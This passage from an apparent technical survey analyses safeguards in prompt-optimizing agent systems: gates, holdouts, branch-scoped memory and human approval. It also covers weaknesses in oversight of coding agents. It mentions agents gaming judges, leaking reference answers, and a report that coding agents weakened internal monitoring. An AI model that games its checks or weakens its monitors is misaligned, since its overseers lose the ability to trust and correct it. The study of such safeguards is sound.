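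PROCTOR starts new instances of the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher in each iteration. An instance that kept its context could carry an early misunderstanding into every later diagnosis, or keep using information it should have seen only once. Only the prompt and a scorecard of pass rates, verdicts, retries and patch summaries carry over between iterations, and the Orchestrator controls both.

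Starting afresh also discards experience. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes the opposite design, where one agent diagnoses failures, edits the prompt, tests it and keeps notes on which edits helped. In one case, the agent used what it had learned to choose a prompt it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference is only four examples, but such notes could plausibly help. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) also merges roles, with a single controller that calls the evaluation, reads the results and writes the patch.

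Another experiment by Melcer and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. One version of their optimizer commented on the answer, then on the prompt, and then rewrote the prompt, in separate steps. The other went straight from the evaluation to a new prompt. With correct reference answers, the version with separate steps did significantly better on only one of the three tasks, the logic puzzles, and only when the optimizer adopted each new prompt without validating it. On arithmetic, the other version tended to do better. Separating diagnosis from drafting therefore doesn't reliably produce better prompts. The experiment did not test whether the separation stops errors, which is PROCTOR's reason for using it.

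### The acceptance rule, with one patch worked through

Let S be the current prompt and p a patch. M(p) is the result of the fixed checks, T(p) is the Teacher's verdict, and R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. PROCTOR's rule is:

- apply p to S only if M(p) = pass and T(p) = pass
- keep p only if R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

The fixed checks run first, and the Teacher's approval cannot override a failed check. If R falls, the Orchestrator restores the previous prompt.

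Suppose the online shop uses PROCTOR and has 40 test cases with known correct outcomes. The Orchestrator sets eight aside as a holdout and uses the other 32 for training. The agent passes 24 of the 32, so R(S) is 75%. Several of the failures involve customers who paid partly by card and partly with store credit.

1. The Critic reads the failed training cases and reports that the agent refunded the order total to the card without considering the other payment method.
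2. The Optimizer drafts a patch: "Before a refund, open the order's payment record and return to each payment method the amount it paid."
3. The Orchestrator rejects the draft, because one of PROCTOR's fixed checks forbids new text that tells the agent to open files or call outside services. M(p) = fail, and the Teacher never sees it.
4. The Optimizer tries again: "Return to each payment method the amount it paid." This version passes the fixed checks.
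5. The Teacher finds the rule general, concise and possible to follow, so T(p) = pass.
6. The Orchestrator applies the patch and reruns the training cases. The agent now passes 27 of 32, or 84.4%, and the patch stays.

The rejected draft was a good rule, the same one ACE added to its playbook in the earlier example. PROCTOR's check makes sense for agents that receive everything they need in the prompt, but a shop's agents have to look things up, so the shop would need a different check. It would also want to run step 6 on a copy of the prompt, because PROCTOR applies a patch before testing it, and customers shouldn't have to deal with agents using an untested rule.

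A patch can fail at three points, and the system retries differently at each. If the patch fails a fixed check, the Optimizer uses up a retry and drafts another version. If the Teacher rejects it, the Optimizer can revise it, up to three attempts. During these revisions the Optimizer keeps the conversation, including the Teacher's objections, which is an exception to the rule about starting afresh. If the patch passes both reviews but the training score falls, the Orchestrator undoes it and a new iteration begins with a new Critic. The process stops after three iterations in a row without an improvement in the training score.

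Because R must not fall but need not rise, a patch that changes nothing on the training cases can stay, even if it is wrong about something those cases don't cover. The rule from the first example, "If the payment service times out, charge again," passes the fixed checks because it contains no examples, mentions no files and doesn't change the prompt's format. If timeouts are rare, the 32 training cases may well include none. The rule is then unlikely to change R, and the decision depends entirely on the Teacher, which has never seen how the payment service behaves.

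A false rule can raise the score. One task that Melcer and colleagues used was a puzzle about who is lying, where the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". A model acting as critic wrongly insisted that one such puzzle had a definite solution, and the optimizer turned this into an instruction that these puzzles always have definite answers. The instruction was false, but it improved the agent's accuracy because the agent had been answering "unknown" far too often. PROCTOR's acceptance rule would keep the instruction because it raised the pass rate.

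### Fixed checks, held-out cases and unpassable cases

The Orchestrator runs four fixed checks on each patch:

| Check | Rejects a patch that |
|---|---|
| Example limit | Adds more than one example |
| Edit limit | Makes more than two edits to the instructions, or more than five if the Critic has called for restructuring |
| Tool instructions | Tells the agent to read files, search, run commands or call services |
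| Format | Leaves a prompt that the software can't read, or changes the task or the required form of the output |

The format check would stop the gutted prompt that won because of the default score of 3. It also guards against the reverse error. One patch changed the output from a single object to a list, and the scoring program crashed on the agent's answers even though they were correct. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of agents by fixing the formats that control routing and stopping, so the optimizer cannot edit them. This turns many crashes into ordinary mistakes that the system can measure, though in both designs a well-formed answer can still be wrong.

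The limits on edits and examples make it harder to copy test cases into the prompt, but Wahi notes that one edit can still replace a large block of text, and many small patches can add up to a lot of memorised detail. The check for tool instructions only detects phrasings that somebody has listed.

The Optimizer also works from different limits than the Orchestrator enforces. The written rules that all the subagents read allow four edits and three examples per patch, while the fixed checks normally allow two edits and one example. The Orchestrator can therefore reject a patch that follows the written rules exactly. This wastes a retry but doesn't corrupt the prompt, and generating both sets of limits from one file would fix the mismatch.

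None of the four checks would have prevented the deletion of the tax rules. Deleting them takes only a few edits, adds no examples and leaves the format intact. The training score would rise because of the wrong label, so the Teacher would have to notice that the deleted rules were correct.

The Teacher is also supposed to tell useful specific rules from memorised ones. It should pass a limit on contract length that comes from a professional standard, but reject the same limit if the Optimizer guessed it from three failed cases. The wording could be identical in both cases, and the Teacher receives only the text and whatever context the Orchestrator supplies. The Teacher also looks for stretches of about ten words copied from a training case. Ordinary code could do this more reliably, and it isn't obvious why a model does it instead.

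PROCTOR keeps a holdout to check whether a prompt has merely adapted to its training cases. For suites of at least 20 cases, it sets aside about a fifth, and the published settings limit the holdout to between four and eight cases. The subagents never see these cases, and the Orchestrator sees only the overall pass rate. It treats that rate as a warning sign and bases its decisions on the training score. Keeping the holdout rate out of these decisions matters because, as Wahi notes, even a single overall score leaks information if it repeatedly influences which prompts survive.

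In the largest run, PROCTOR used 81 cases for training and 19 as a holdout, more than its own settings allow. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 on the holdout. The developer considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalization. The similar gains are encouraging, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by up to one case.

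PROCTOR also deliberately includes cases that agents should fail, because no honest analysis would give the reference answer. If an agent passes one, the system checks whether reference answers have leaked before it accepts any results. The idea came from an accident. One of the 47 contract cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and the agents that had access to reference answers passed it.

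An unpassable case can reveal a leak that nobody thought of, but Wahi treats a pass as a warning, not proof of cheating, since a badly written case or an unrelated bug could also cause one. An agent could also use leaked answers selectively and fail the unpassable case. Wahi recommends reporting these cases separately from the main score. Doing so would also suit PROCTOR's acceptance rule, because otherwise a patch that led the agent to pass one would raise R.

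### Thirteen rejections and reversions

PROCTOR's developer counted 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 iterations on ten suites:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the judge's criteria | 1 |
| The agent passed an unpassable case | 1 |

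In each of the six reversions, the patch passed the fixed checks and the Teacher approved it, and only the test showed that the agent then did worse. One patch lowered the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. On a suite of nine cases, the smallest the developer used, that would be a fall from eight passes to three. Some of the other reversions could be noise if they involved a single case, but noise doesn't easily explain a fall this large.

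Six in about 50 iterations is roughly one in eight, which suggests that the system would have been considerably more likely to accept a bad draft with the Teacher alone. The count excludes drafts that the Teacher rejected, so it doesn't measure how much the Teacher contributed.

The developer is too generous in describing all 13 events as bad promotions that did not happen. The placeholder incident is the gutted prompt described earlier. The selection step had promoted that prompt, and by the developer's account only a human audit caught it, so it doesn't belong in a count of what the automatic gates stopped. The unpassable case is doubtful for a similar reason, because the known incident of this kind involved the accidental case, before such cases became a formal safeguard. Both rejections for too many examples are consistent with the mismatch in written limits, and there is no evidence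 that those patches would have done harm. The six reversions and the three patches with tool instructions are the stronger evidence.

Each time the Teacher rejects a draft, the Optimizer gets more information about what the Teacher will accept. By the third attempt, the Optimizer may have written a better rule, or it may just have found wording that this Teacher is more likely to accept. The same process produced the stock passage full of approved terms, but here the judge is also one of the safeguards. The limit of three attempts restrains this process, and the test on training cases offers some protection if the rule affects those cases. The scorecard records both retries and pass rates, so it could be used to check whether patches that needed three attempts do worse in testing.

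The Teacher and the Optimizer also come from the same model family, so they may both accept the same bad arguments. Other researchers have studied this problem directly.

### The cost of separate roles

In the run with 100 cases, the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens. Testing used about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. One cycle took 14 minutes, most of it spent on testing. The fixed checks use almost no compute, so it makes sense to run them first, then the Teacher, then the tests.

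Saving money is a poor reason to merge the roles. Even if a single free call replaced all three subagents, the total cost would fall by only about 0.03%. A second Teacher from another model family would be just as affordable. These figures come from one run, and the ratio of testing cost to role cost would be smaller for short tasks that cost little to test. A system like ACE, which skips the acceptance test, spends a much larger share of its budget on the roles.

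No gate rejected anything in that run. The Teacher accepted the first draft, and performance didn't fall. The developer regards the gates as protection against rare but serious failures. On that view, they would be worthwhile even if a long run passed without a rejection.

### How far the evidence goes

These results all come from one author, who designed the system and decided how to count its successes. PROCTOR ran on two model sizes from one family, and the tasks involved legal and commercial documents or code quality. Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. The software runs on internal infrastructure and isn't public, so other engineers could rebuild the design from the published rules but couldn't reproduce the numbers.

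Small suites are a particular problem for a rule that keeps patches based on pass rate. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined three optimizers that edit the written procedures agents follow. They replayed each optimizer's acceptance rule on candidates identical to the starting text, so any apparent gain had to come from luck in the scores. With at most 30 tasks for choosing between candidates, luck alone could produce gains as large as those reported for the optimizers. On fresh tasks, the average success rate of sixteen optimized procedures was only 0.1 points higher than the original's, and they used about 16% more input tokens.

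Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting an edit only if its gain is larger than chance would produce. PROCTOR requires only that the score not fall, so its prompt could collect many rules that do nothing useful. The edit limit slows this, but the prompt can keep growing.

A stricter gate can reject good changes by chance. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested a gate that rejected prompts with a net regression on validation items. In three runs on a question-answering benchmark, the original prompt failed this gate when the researchers retested it, because one or two items had changed from right to wrong. On another benchmark, the gate lowered average accuracy from 0.720–0.780 to 0.497–0.612 because it often returned the system to the original prompt. PROCTOR could lose good patches in the same way, especially in a suite where one case is worth five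 or ten points.

It's also unclear how much of a gate's benefit comes from blocking bad changes. When Melcer and colleagues added a validation step to their puzzle experiment, it produced a significant gain if the optimizer had five drafts to choose from, but not if it had only one. In that setting, validation seems to have helped mostly by picking out an unusually good draft. PROCTOR tests one patch at a time, so it may get less of this benefit.

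The main gap is the lack of a comparison with merged roles. The six reversions support testing patches before keeping them, but a single agent's patches could be tested in the same way. The three rejected patches with tool instructions support a fixed check, which would work just as well on a single agent's drafts. Neither result shows whether having a separate Critic, Optimizer and Teacher helps. As with ACE, finding out would take an experiment with planted errors, comparing PROCTOR with a single agent behind the same gate. Each run uses 45 million tokens, so repeating the experiment often enough to rule out luck would be expensive, though smaller suites of cheaper tasks could make it affordable.

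## Limiting a change to one task family or one agent's role

PROCTOR's checks decide whether a patch takes effect, but a patch that passes them reaches every instance that reads the prompt. A system can also restrict which agents read a new rule. It can show a lesson about returns only to agents handling returns, or change the prompt of only one role in a team. In the formula for spoiled tasks, this reduces the number of agents and tasks that a bad rule affects, but not the chance of accepting the rule.

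The main systems in this section limit where a change applies. They do not by themselves separate observers from proposers, and a designer could combine them with either a single model that fills every role or PROCTOR's four components.

### One rule that helps returns and harms lost-parcel claims

Suppose the online shop's agents handle 80 returns and 30 claims for lost parcels each day. Some customers have received refunds for items they never sent back, so the system drafts this rule:

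> Refund an order only after the warehouse has scanned the item.

The rule is right for returns, but the warehouse will never scan a lost parcel, so a customer who files a claim for one never gets the money. In a single shared playbook such as ACE's, every agent reads the rule. If the rule fixes 40 returns a day and makes all 30 claims fail, the agents still get 10 more tasks right than before. A gate that compares only overall pass rates, as PROCTOR's does, would keep the rule.

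Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, measured a conflict like this on BFCL, a benchmark in which agents serve requests by calling software tools. In one group of tasks, the agent must ask the user for missing details, while in the other, the request contains everything and unnecessary questions count against the agent. GEPA, the prompt optimizer from the ACE experiments, rewrote one shared section of the prompt using 50 tasks from the first group and then 50 from the second. Accuracy on the first group rose by 15.5 points while GEPA was learning from it, but only 2.5 of those points remained after it learned from the second.

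### How RIZZ routes a task to a branch

*RIZZ* (Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate memory, or branch, for each kind of task. A branch holds successful examples, if-then rules distilled from batches of those examples, past mistakes and background information. RIZZ chooses a branch for each task as follows:

1. A language model acting as a judge gives the task a label with two parts, a function and an application. A returned lamp might get "issue-refund/returned-item".
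2. RIZZ compares the label's embedding with those of existing labels. If the application part has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with an existing one, RIZZ adopts the existing wording.
3. Otherwise, it looks at branches with the same function and compares the words in the application part. The overlap J is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both labels. RIZZ reuses the best-matching branch if J is at least 0.40.
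4. If no branch matches and the system has room for another, RIZZ creates one.

In the shop, "lost-parcel" shares no words with "returned-item", so claims and returns get separate branches. But if the judge had chosen "lost-parcel-refund" and "returned-parcel-refund", the labels would share two of their four distinct words. J would be 0.5, and both kinds of task would share a branch. Whether claims and returns are separated can therefore depend on how the judge words the labels.

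After the agent answers, a verifier scores the answer from 0 to 1, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. RIZZ stores an example only if its score is high enough, and it records whether each rule the agent saw was helpful or harmful. It also merges redundant branches from time to time and deletes stale ones. Because the verifier scores only answers, agents start using a new rule before RIZZ has any score for the rule itself.

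### What a rule needs before it leaves its branch

RIZZ's branches offer less isolation than their name, "zero-interference zones", suggests. New lessons go into one branch, but the system searches every branch for rules to show the agent. Only past mistakes stay local. It ranks the rules by this score:

score = similarity to the task × weight

weight = 1 + 0.3 × (helpful marks − harmful marks), limited to between 0.3 and 3

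Suppose the warehouse rule has eight more helpful marks than harmful ones, which gives it the maximum weight of 3. If its similarity to a lost-parcel claim is 0.5, it scores 1.5. A new, correct rule about lost parcels, with a similarity of 0.8 and no marks yet, scores 0.8. Each rule has a single pair of counters, so successes on returns can keep the warehouse rule's weight high even while it harms the handling of claims.

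Goel and colleagues also describe layered playbooks, with one for each branch, one for each family of branches and one for the whole system. In the shop, an agent handling a lost parcel would read the lost-parcel playbook, the family playbook on refunds and the global playbook. The warehouse rule would stay in the returns branch, so it would spoil none of the 30 claims unless the router sent some of them to that branch. The instruction "Tell the customer how long the refund will take" could move up to the family playbook once it had worked for both returns and claims.

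Goel and colleagues say that a rule should be promoted only after repeated verified success, and that broad promotion should require evidence from several branches, but they don't specify how many successes or branches. The family and global playbooks appear only in an appendix that compares RIZZ with earlier work. None of the experiments tests promotion, so any benefit of the layered playbook has not yet been measured.

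Other systems have more definite promotion rules. *Principles that Guide, Actions that Inform* (2026) admits a general principle only when its evidence covers at least two types of task. *MemCo* (2026) first removes local details, turning a record about "kettle 1" and "stoveburner 1" into one about heating any object that can hold liquid. Records that it can't generalize stay local. It then applies a test based on the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for a success rate. Three successes in three attempts give a 95% interval starting at about 44%, while thirty in thirty give one starting at about 89%, so such a test can prevent a rule from being promoted after only a few chance successes.

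Either test could still promote the warehouse rule. Returned clothes and returned lamps might count as two types of task, and the rule could succeed hundreds of times on both. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* that a guideline with a lot of supporting evidence backfired in their own system. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example of why local evidence isn't enough. In one game, the horizontal controls are mirrored, and all three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the direction they had learned on level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong. Checking the log of level 4 could not have revealed the mistake, because the belief was true there.

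Before promoting a rule, a system therefore needs to test it on the new tasks it would apply to. The system can also write the limit into the rule. For example, "For returns, refund only after the warehouse has scanned the item" would be safe in a global playbook if agents follow the condition. Generalizing tends to remove such conditions. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared separate memories for 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, with one memory consolidated across all of them. According to a model's labels, the single memory gathered overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast. It also led to worse results.

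### How much the branches help

Goel and colleagues compared RIZZ with ACE, A-Mem (which stores lessons as a network of linked notes), and Claude Haiku 4.5 without memory. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | No memory | A-Mem | ACE | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench: several kinds of task, interleaved | 60.1 | 62.3 | 17.2 | 63.4 |
| TRACE: eight kinds of task in sequence | 63.7 | 63.0 | 4.7 | 70.6 |
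| LongMemEval-S: questions about long chat histories | 20.2 | 32.2 | 8.2 | 48.4 |
| τ-bench: customer service with tools | 35.2 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The first three ACE scores are weak evidence on whether rules for one kind of task mislead agents on another. On TRACE and LongMemEval-S, ACE's prompts grew beyond the model's 200,000-token limit, which made many calls fail before the model could answer. On StreamBench's medical questions, the scoring program took the first number in ACE's long answers as the diagnosis. In the answers that Goel and colleagues checked, ACE chose the right diagnosis about 70% of the time but was marked correct in only 9% of them. The τ-bench comparison is fairer, and RIZZ leads by 3 points, which would be about five of the benchmark's usual 165 tasks.

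In an ablation on 1,000 TRACE examples with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, the full system scored 50.5. It scored 48.5 with all tasks in a single branch and 43.9 when the agent saw none of the verified lessons in memory, so having the lessons mattered more than dividing them into branches. Three runs of the same configuration with different random seeds, on 720 examples, differed by up to 1.5 points, so the 2-point effect of branching is not much larger than the noise.

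These experiments also don't measure containment directly, because Goel and colleagues never planted a harmful rule in one branch and counted failures in the others. They report that tasks from different TRACE datasets never shared a branch, but rules can cross between branches even when routing is perfect.

### Routing errors and slower sharing

The router can also fail. On 720 TRACE examples, RIZZ scored 59.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 52.2 with GPT-4.1. This difference is more than three times the effect of removing the branches in the ablation, though the two experiments used different samples.

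A router that relies on similarity has trouble with tasks that look alike but need opposite actions. Chen and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which retrieves the most similar stored lesson for each task. ReasoningBank's gain on the BFCL tasks with missing details fell from 12.5 points to 4.5 after it learned from the tasks with complete requests. *STRATA* (2026) describes a worse case in ScienceWorld, where a memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent with no memory could solve. STRATA links procedures with opposite goals so the agent also sees a warning. These links raised its ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

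A narrow branch also has fewer examples to learn from. On DS-1000, a set of Python data-analysis problems, RIZZ spread its experience over about forty branches, most with fewer than ten examples. It scored 46.7, compared with 53.6 for the model without memory. Merging the branches by software library didn't fix this, so small branches may not fully explain the low score.

Strict isolation would give up some of the gains from shared memory, because each branch would have to discover useful lessons separately. If the shop's returns agents learn that the payment service fails every night at two, the lost-parcel agents should know too. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) found that memories from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, improved results on seven other benchmarks without harming any of them. Jayaram and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate on AppWorld rose by 9.5 points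 when it could read all 191 stored guidelines, though they conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model.

### Choosing one role's prompt to change

When each agent has its own role and prompt, a system can limit a change to one role. This keeps the new text out of the other agents' prompts, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks affected. If one agent approves every refund, a bad rule in its prompt applies to every refund.

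*IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the agent whose improvement would help the team most. It writes up to ten altered versions of one agent's prompt and runs the whole team with each, keeping the other prompts and all the models fixed. The team's loss is 1 minus its average score. For each altered prompt, the method calculates

response = (loss with the altered prompt − original loss) / distance between the two prompts

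where the distance is between the prompts' embeddings. If the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.26 and the distance is 0.2, the response is −0.2. The method then fits a vector g that predicts the response from the direction of the change. The agent's priority score is the length of g, so an agent scores highly if small changes to its prompt have large effects on the team's result.

A high score can come entirely from changes that made things worse. The method treats such a score as promising because, in a linear model, reversing a harmful change would help. Prompts don't necessarily work this way, and Mao and colleagues instruct their optimizer not to invent an opposite rule just because a change did harm.

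The method was tested on six teams of two to five agents that wrote code, answered questions or solved maths problems. Rewriting the prompt of the agent it chose raised the team's score by an average of 3.81 points, compared with 1.85 for an agent chosen at random. Always picking the best agent in hindsight would have gained 3.90. With only three altered prompts per agent, the gain fell to 2.45, so the method needs many runs of the whole team.

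Mao and colleagues also optimized each agent's prompt separately to see how much choosing that agent would have helped. They picked the best draft using one set of tasks and used a second set to help decide whether to accept it. Even so, for 4 of the 20 agents, the final prompt lowered the team's average score on the test tasks. The largest drop was 1.0 point, from changing the agent that formats answers in a reading task.

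Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, look for the weakest role or round in a debate. Several agents answer a question over a number of rounds, and an aggregator summarizes their answers after each one. Language models acting as critics score the parts:

- role credit = the average over all rounds of λ × (score for the agent's message) + (1 − λ) × (score for its contribution to the group)
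- round credit = the score for that round's summary

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. The method first rewrites the prompts of low-credit roles while the aggregator prompts stay fixed, then rewrites the aggregator prompts of low-credit rounds while the role prompts stay fixed. For roles, the experiments used a simpler version that scored each agent's final answer and rewrote the two worst prompts.

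Li and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model, question set and debate format. Their method raised accuracy by an average of about 2.9 points over the original prompts, compared with 1.8 for MIPRO, an optimizer that doesn't use these credits. Their method starts from prompts MIPRO has already improved, so the credit-guided edits seem to add only about 1.1 points. Accuracy fell in 4 of the 24 combinations, although they describe the gains as consistent.

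Li and colleagues separate diagnosis from drafting through instructions. They use one prompt to have a model explain an agent's errors without rewriting anything, and another to request the new prompt. They don't describe an independent gate.

### When a correct change misleads the next agent

A rule restricted to one role can still affect other agents that use that role's output. Suppose a shop's refund agent adopts a rule to report the amount returned to each payment method. For a $42 lamp, it now writes "$30 to card, $12 to store credit" instead of "$42". The agent that emails customers copies the first amount it finds, so it tells the customer to expect $30. The refund agent's new rule is correct and would pass a test of that agent alone, so only a test that includes the final email would find the problem.

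The weakest agent may be the wrong one to change. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a four-step customer-service pipeline that rewrites the request, makes a plan, chooses a tool and writes the reply. They replaced each step's output with a stronger model's and found that choosing the tool caused the most trouble. They then added five corrected examples to the prompt of one step at a time. The table gives the change in their failure index, where negative numbers are improvements.

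| Model | Examples added to the tool-choosing step | Examples added to the request-rewriting step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

The difference between the two steps was statistically significant for the first two models, but the improvement from changing the request-rewriting step was not significant on its own. Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps had adapted to the tool-choosing step's usual mistakes, so correcting those mistakes disrupted them. But when they inserted the correct tool choice directly, GPT-4o mini's failure index fell by about 2.0. The later steps could evidently use correct choices, which makes this explanation less convincing. The added examples may instead have made the tool choices worse. The experiment covers only the first action in retail tasks, with one arrangement of steps,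 but it is evidence against automatically rewriting whichever role a critic scores lowest.

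## Human approval of what agents write to shared files

Testing a change requires tasks with known answers, and some work has none. A mathematical model of a candy market can be consistent and still describe the market wrongly, and no program can check for this kind of error. One response is to let agents draft and criticise but leave every decision to a person.

*pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes such a system for developing economic theory. The system takes a researcher's puzzle through stages such as choosing a family of standard models, setting out assumptions, deriving propositions and searching for counterexamples. A separate agent handles each stage and writes its result to a named file in a shared workspace. The agents communicate only through these files, so everything that passes between them is on record, and the researcher can edit a file before the next agent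 reads it.

Nine further agents, which Zhu and colleagues call gates, read the files. Each looks for one kind of failure, such as a proof that skips a case, and gives a verdict of PASS or REFRAME. A REFRAME verdict pauses the run and comes with a reason, a severity and a stage to return to. The researcher can go back to that stage, overrule the verdict with a written justification, edit the file or end the run. The table of roles lists gates as reviewers because only the researcher can enforce a verdict. The researcher also reviews the work at six scheduled points, even if every gate has passed it.

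### Why a majority of agents cannot certify a result

One of the design's three principles is to catch an error while the choice behind it is still visible. A finished manuscript doesn't show which model families the system rejected or which step of a proof it assumed, so every stage has to save a file.

Another principle is that a checker that cannot independently verify the right answer may report faults but may not certify that a draft is correct. Each gate is a language model and can make the mistakes it is looking for. If gates certified drafts, the risk of a confident error would move from the drafting agent to the gate, where it would be harder to see. PASS therefore means only that the gate did not find the particular fault it checks for.

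The last principle is to ask for human attention only on decisions that are hard to reverse. The researcher must choose the equilibrium concept, which defines what counts as a stable outcome, before the run continues, because every later proposition depends on it. An overstated interpretation can wait because the researcher can correct it in place at any time.

At one stage, four agents work on the same puzzle. Three propose an economic mechanism, a way to formalise it and a place for it in the literature, and a skeptic attacks all three proposals. The system then passes the proposals to the researcher with the skeptic's objections unresolved, rather than holding a vote. Zhu and colleagues consider any rule for combining the agents' views into one answer to be "certification by majority", which they think a system without an external check cannot justify. If three agents shared a false belief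 about the market, a vote would turn it into an accepted result and discard the objection the researcher needed.

This is a better argument against letting a vote decide than against counting votes at all. Agreement among reviewers who make different mistakes is some evidence that a claim is true. But the system would need an estimate of how different their mistakes are, and these agents may all run on the same model and so make similar ones. The researcher cannot be certain of the right answer either, but brings knowledge of the subject and takes responsibility for the result.

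### Gated and ungated runs on five tasks

Zhu and colleagues ran five tasks twice, once with the full workflow and once as an ordinary request to the same model. Two evaluators, a model and a human economist who knew the authors, compared the manuscripts without knowing which method had produced each one. Both preferred the full workflow on four tasks and the ordinary request on one. Average failure severity, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 1.16 with the workflow and 1.58 without it. Overall usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.10 with the workflow and 2.60 without it.

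The biggest improvement came on a task whose prompt falsely described the US candy market as a monopoly. The ordinary request produced a monopoly model. In the full workflow, a gate rejected the premise, the researcher agreed, and the system built a model of two competing firms. Another gate later found a false proposition about who gains from simpler nutrition labels, and the system rewrote it.

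On a task about education and migration in China, the workflow oversimplified the mechanism. Its checks flagged the risky assumptions, but the decisive errors remained. Zhu and colleagues initially preferred the more polished manuscript, which both evaluators ranked lower. Human approval can evidently be wrong when the text reads well.

Five pairs are too few for firm conclusions. The full workflow also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the usage allowance and received more expert help, so the gates may not have caused the improvement.

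The workspace holds research in progress, where a wrong note can spoil one manuscript. Shared instructions are standing, so the case for a human check before the next agent reads them is stronger. Irreversibility should be judged by the actions a rule triggers, because anyone can delete "charge again", but deleting it doesn't return the money. A person should therefore check rules that trigger costly actions first, and can check a rule about how to greet customers more lightly. The ban on certification applies less fully to shared instructions, because a shop can compare some refunds with payment records.

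### How oversight of coding agents can weaken

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied human oversight in a different setting, an AI company whose agents write much of its own code. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and applied three methods of hazard analysis developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

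- STECA treats published policies as an early design document. It checks whether each control has somebody in charge of it and a way to learn if it is working.
- STPA maps who controls whom, then asks how each command could cause harm by being absent, wrong or late. For example, an order to stop an agent may arrive after the damage because the approval procedure was slow.
- FRAM looks for harm that arises without any part failing. It links each activity to the ones that depend on it, then asks what happens if several are at the lax end of their normal range at the same time.

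The FRAM analysis suggests that reviewers rely on the agent's explanation of its code. Because they receive the code and the explanation together, they tend to check that the code does what the agent intended and may not ask whether the intention was right. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as rushed ones. A shop's reviewer could face the same problem if an agent submitted "charge again" with a fluent paragraph on why waiting after a timeout never works.

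Monitoring can also happen too late. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a model monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week, after automated monitors had filtered the sessions. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to judge which company has better oversight. At both companies, monitoring happens after a session ends, so a warning may come after a change has been merged into the shared code.

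In the online shop, agents meet about 100 timeouts a day. If a warning came 30 minutes after "charge again" took effect, there would already have been about two double charges. If a person then took two days to read the warning, there would be another 200. Monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. Reuters reported OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that agents on routine coding tasks had weakened parts of its internal monitoring.

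Over time, the agents' work can become the standard for judging later work. Agents add code, tests and documents to the codebase, other agents read these as context, and reviewers use them to decide what looks normal. Any consistent bias then enters the tests that are supposed to catch it. Agents write a lot of this material. In the sample of *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026), they wrote 1,478 of 1,997 proposed changes to documentation. After people accepted agents' edits, they deleted nothing from the same files in 34.5% of cases, though they may have found nothing wrong.

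Shared instructions shorten this loop because they tell agents directly what to do. Once the instruction "charge again" is in force, the transcripts will show many agents charging again. An observer that learns what is normal from those transcripts could easily miss the problem.

Carlucci and colleagues didn't watch anyone review code, and public documents describe how oversight should work more than how it does. The researchers present these patterns as hypotheses for companies to check against their own records, so we can't tell from the analysis how often any of the patterns occurs.

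### Who changes instruction files and who reviews the changes

Software repositories provide more direct evidence, because files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md have public histories. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Developers or agents had edited 81.8% of these sets of instructions after creating them. An earlier study of 155 AGENTS.md files, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), found that half had never changed. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files it analysed. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but a large share of these files do change.

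In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 files and found a median gap between changes of about one day for Claude Code and OpenAI Codex files and three days for GitHub Copilot files. Most changes were small additions. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. Reviewers may approve each small addition without noticing how much the file has changed overall. Carlucci and colleagues found the same weakness in published safety frameworks, where reviewers judge code changes one at a time and nobody is clearly responsible for checking their cumulative effect.

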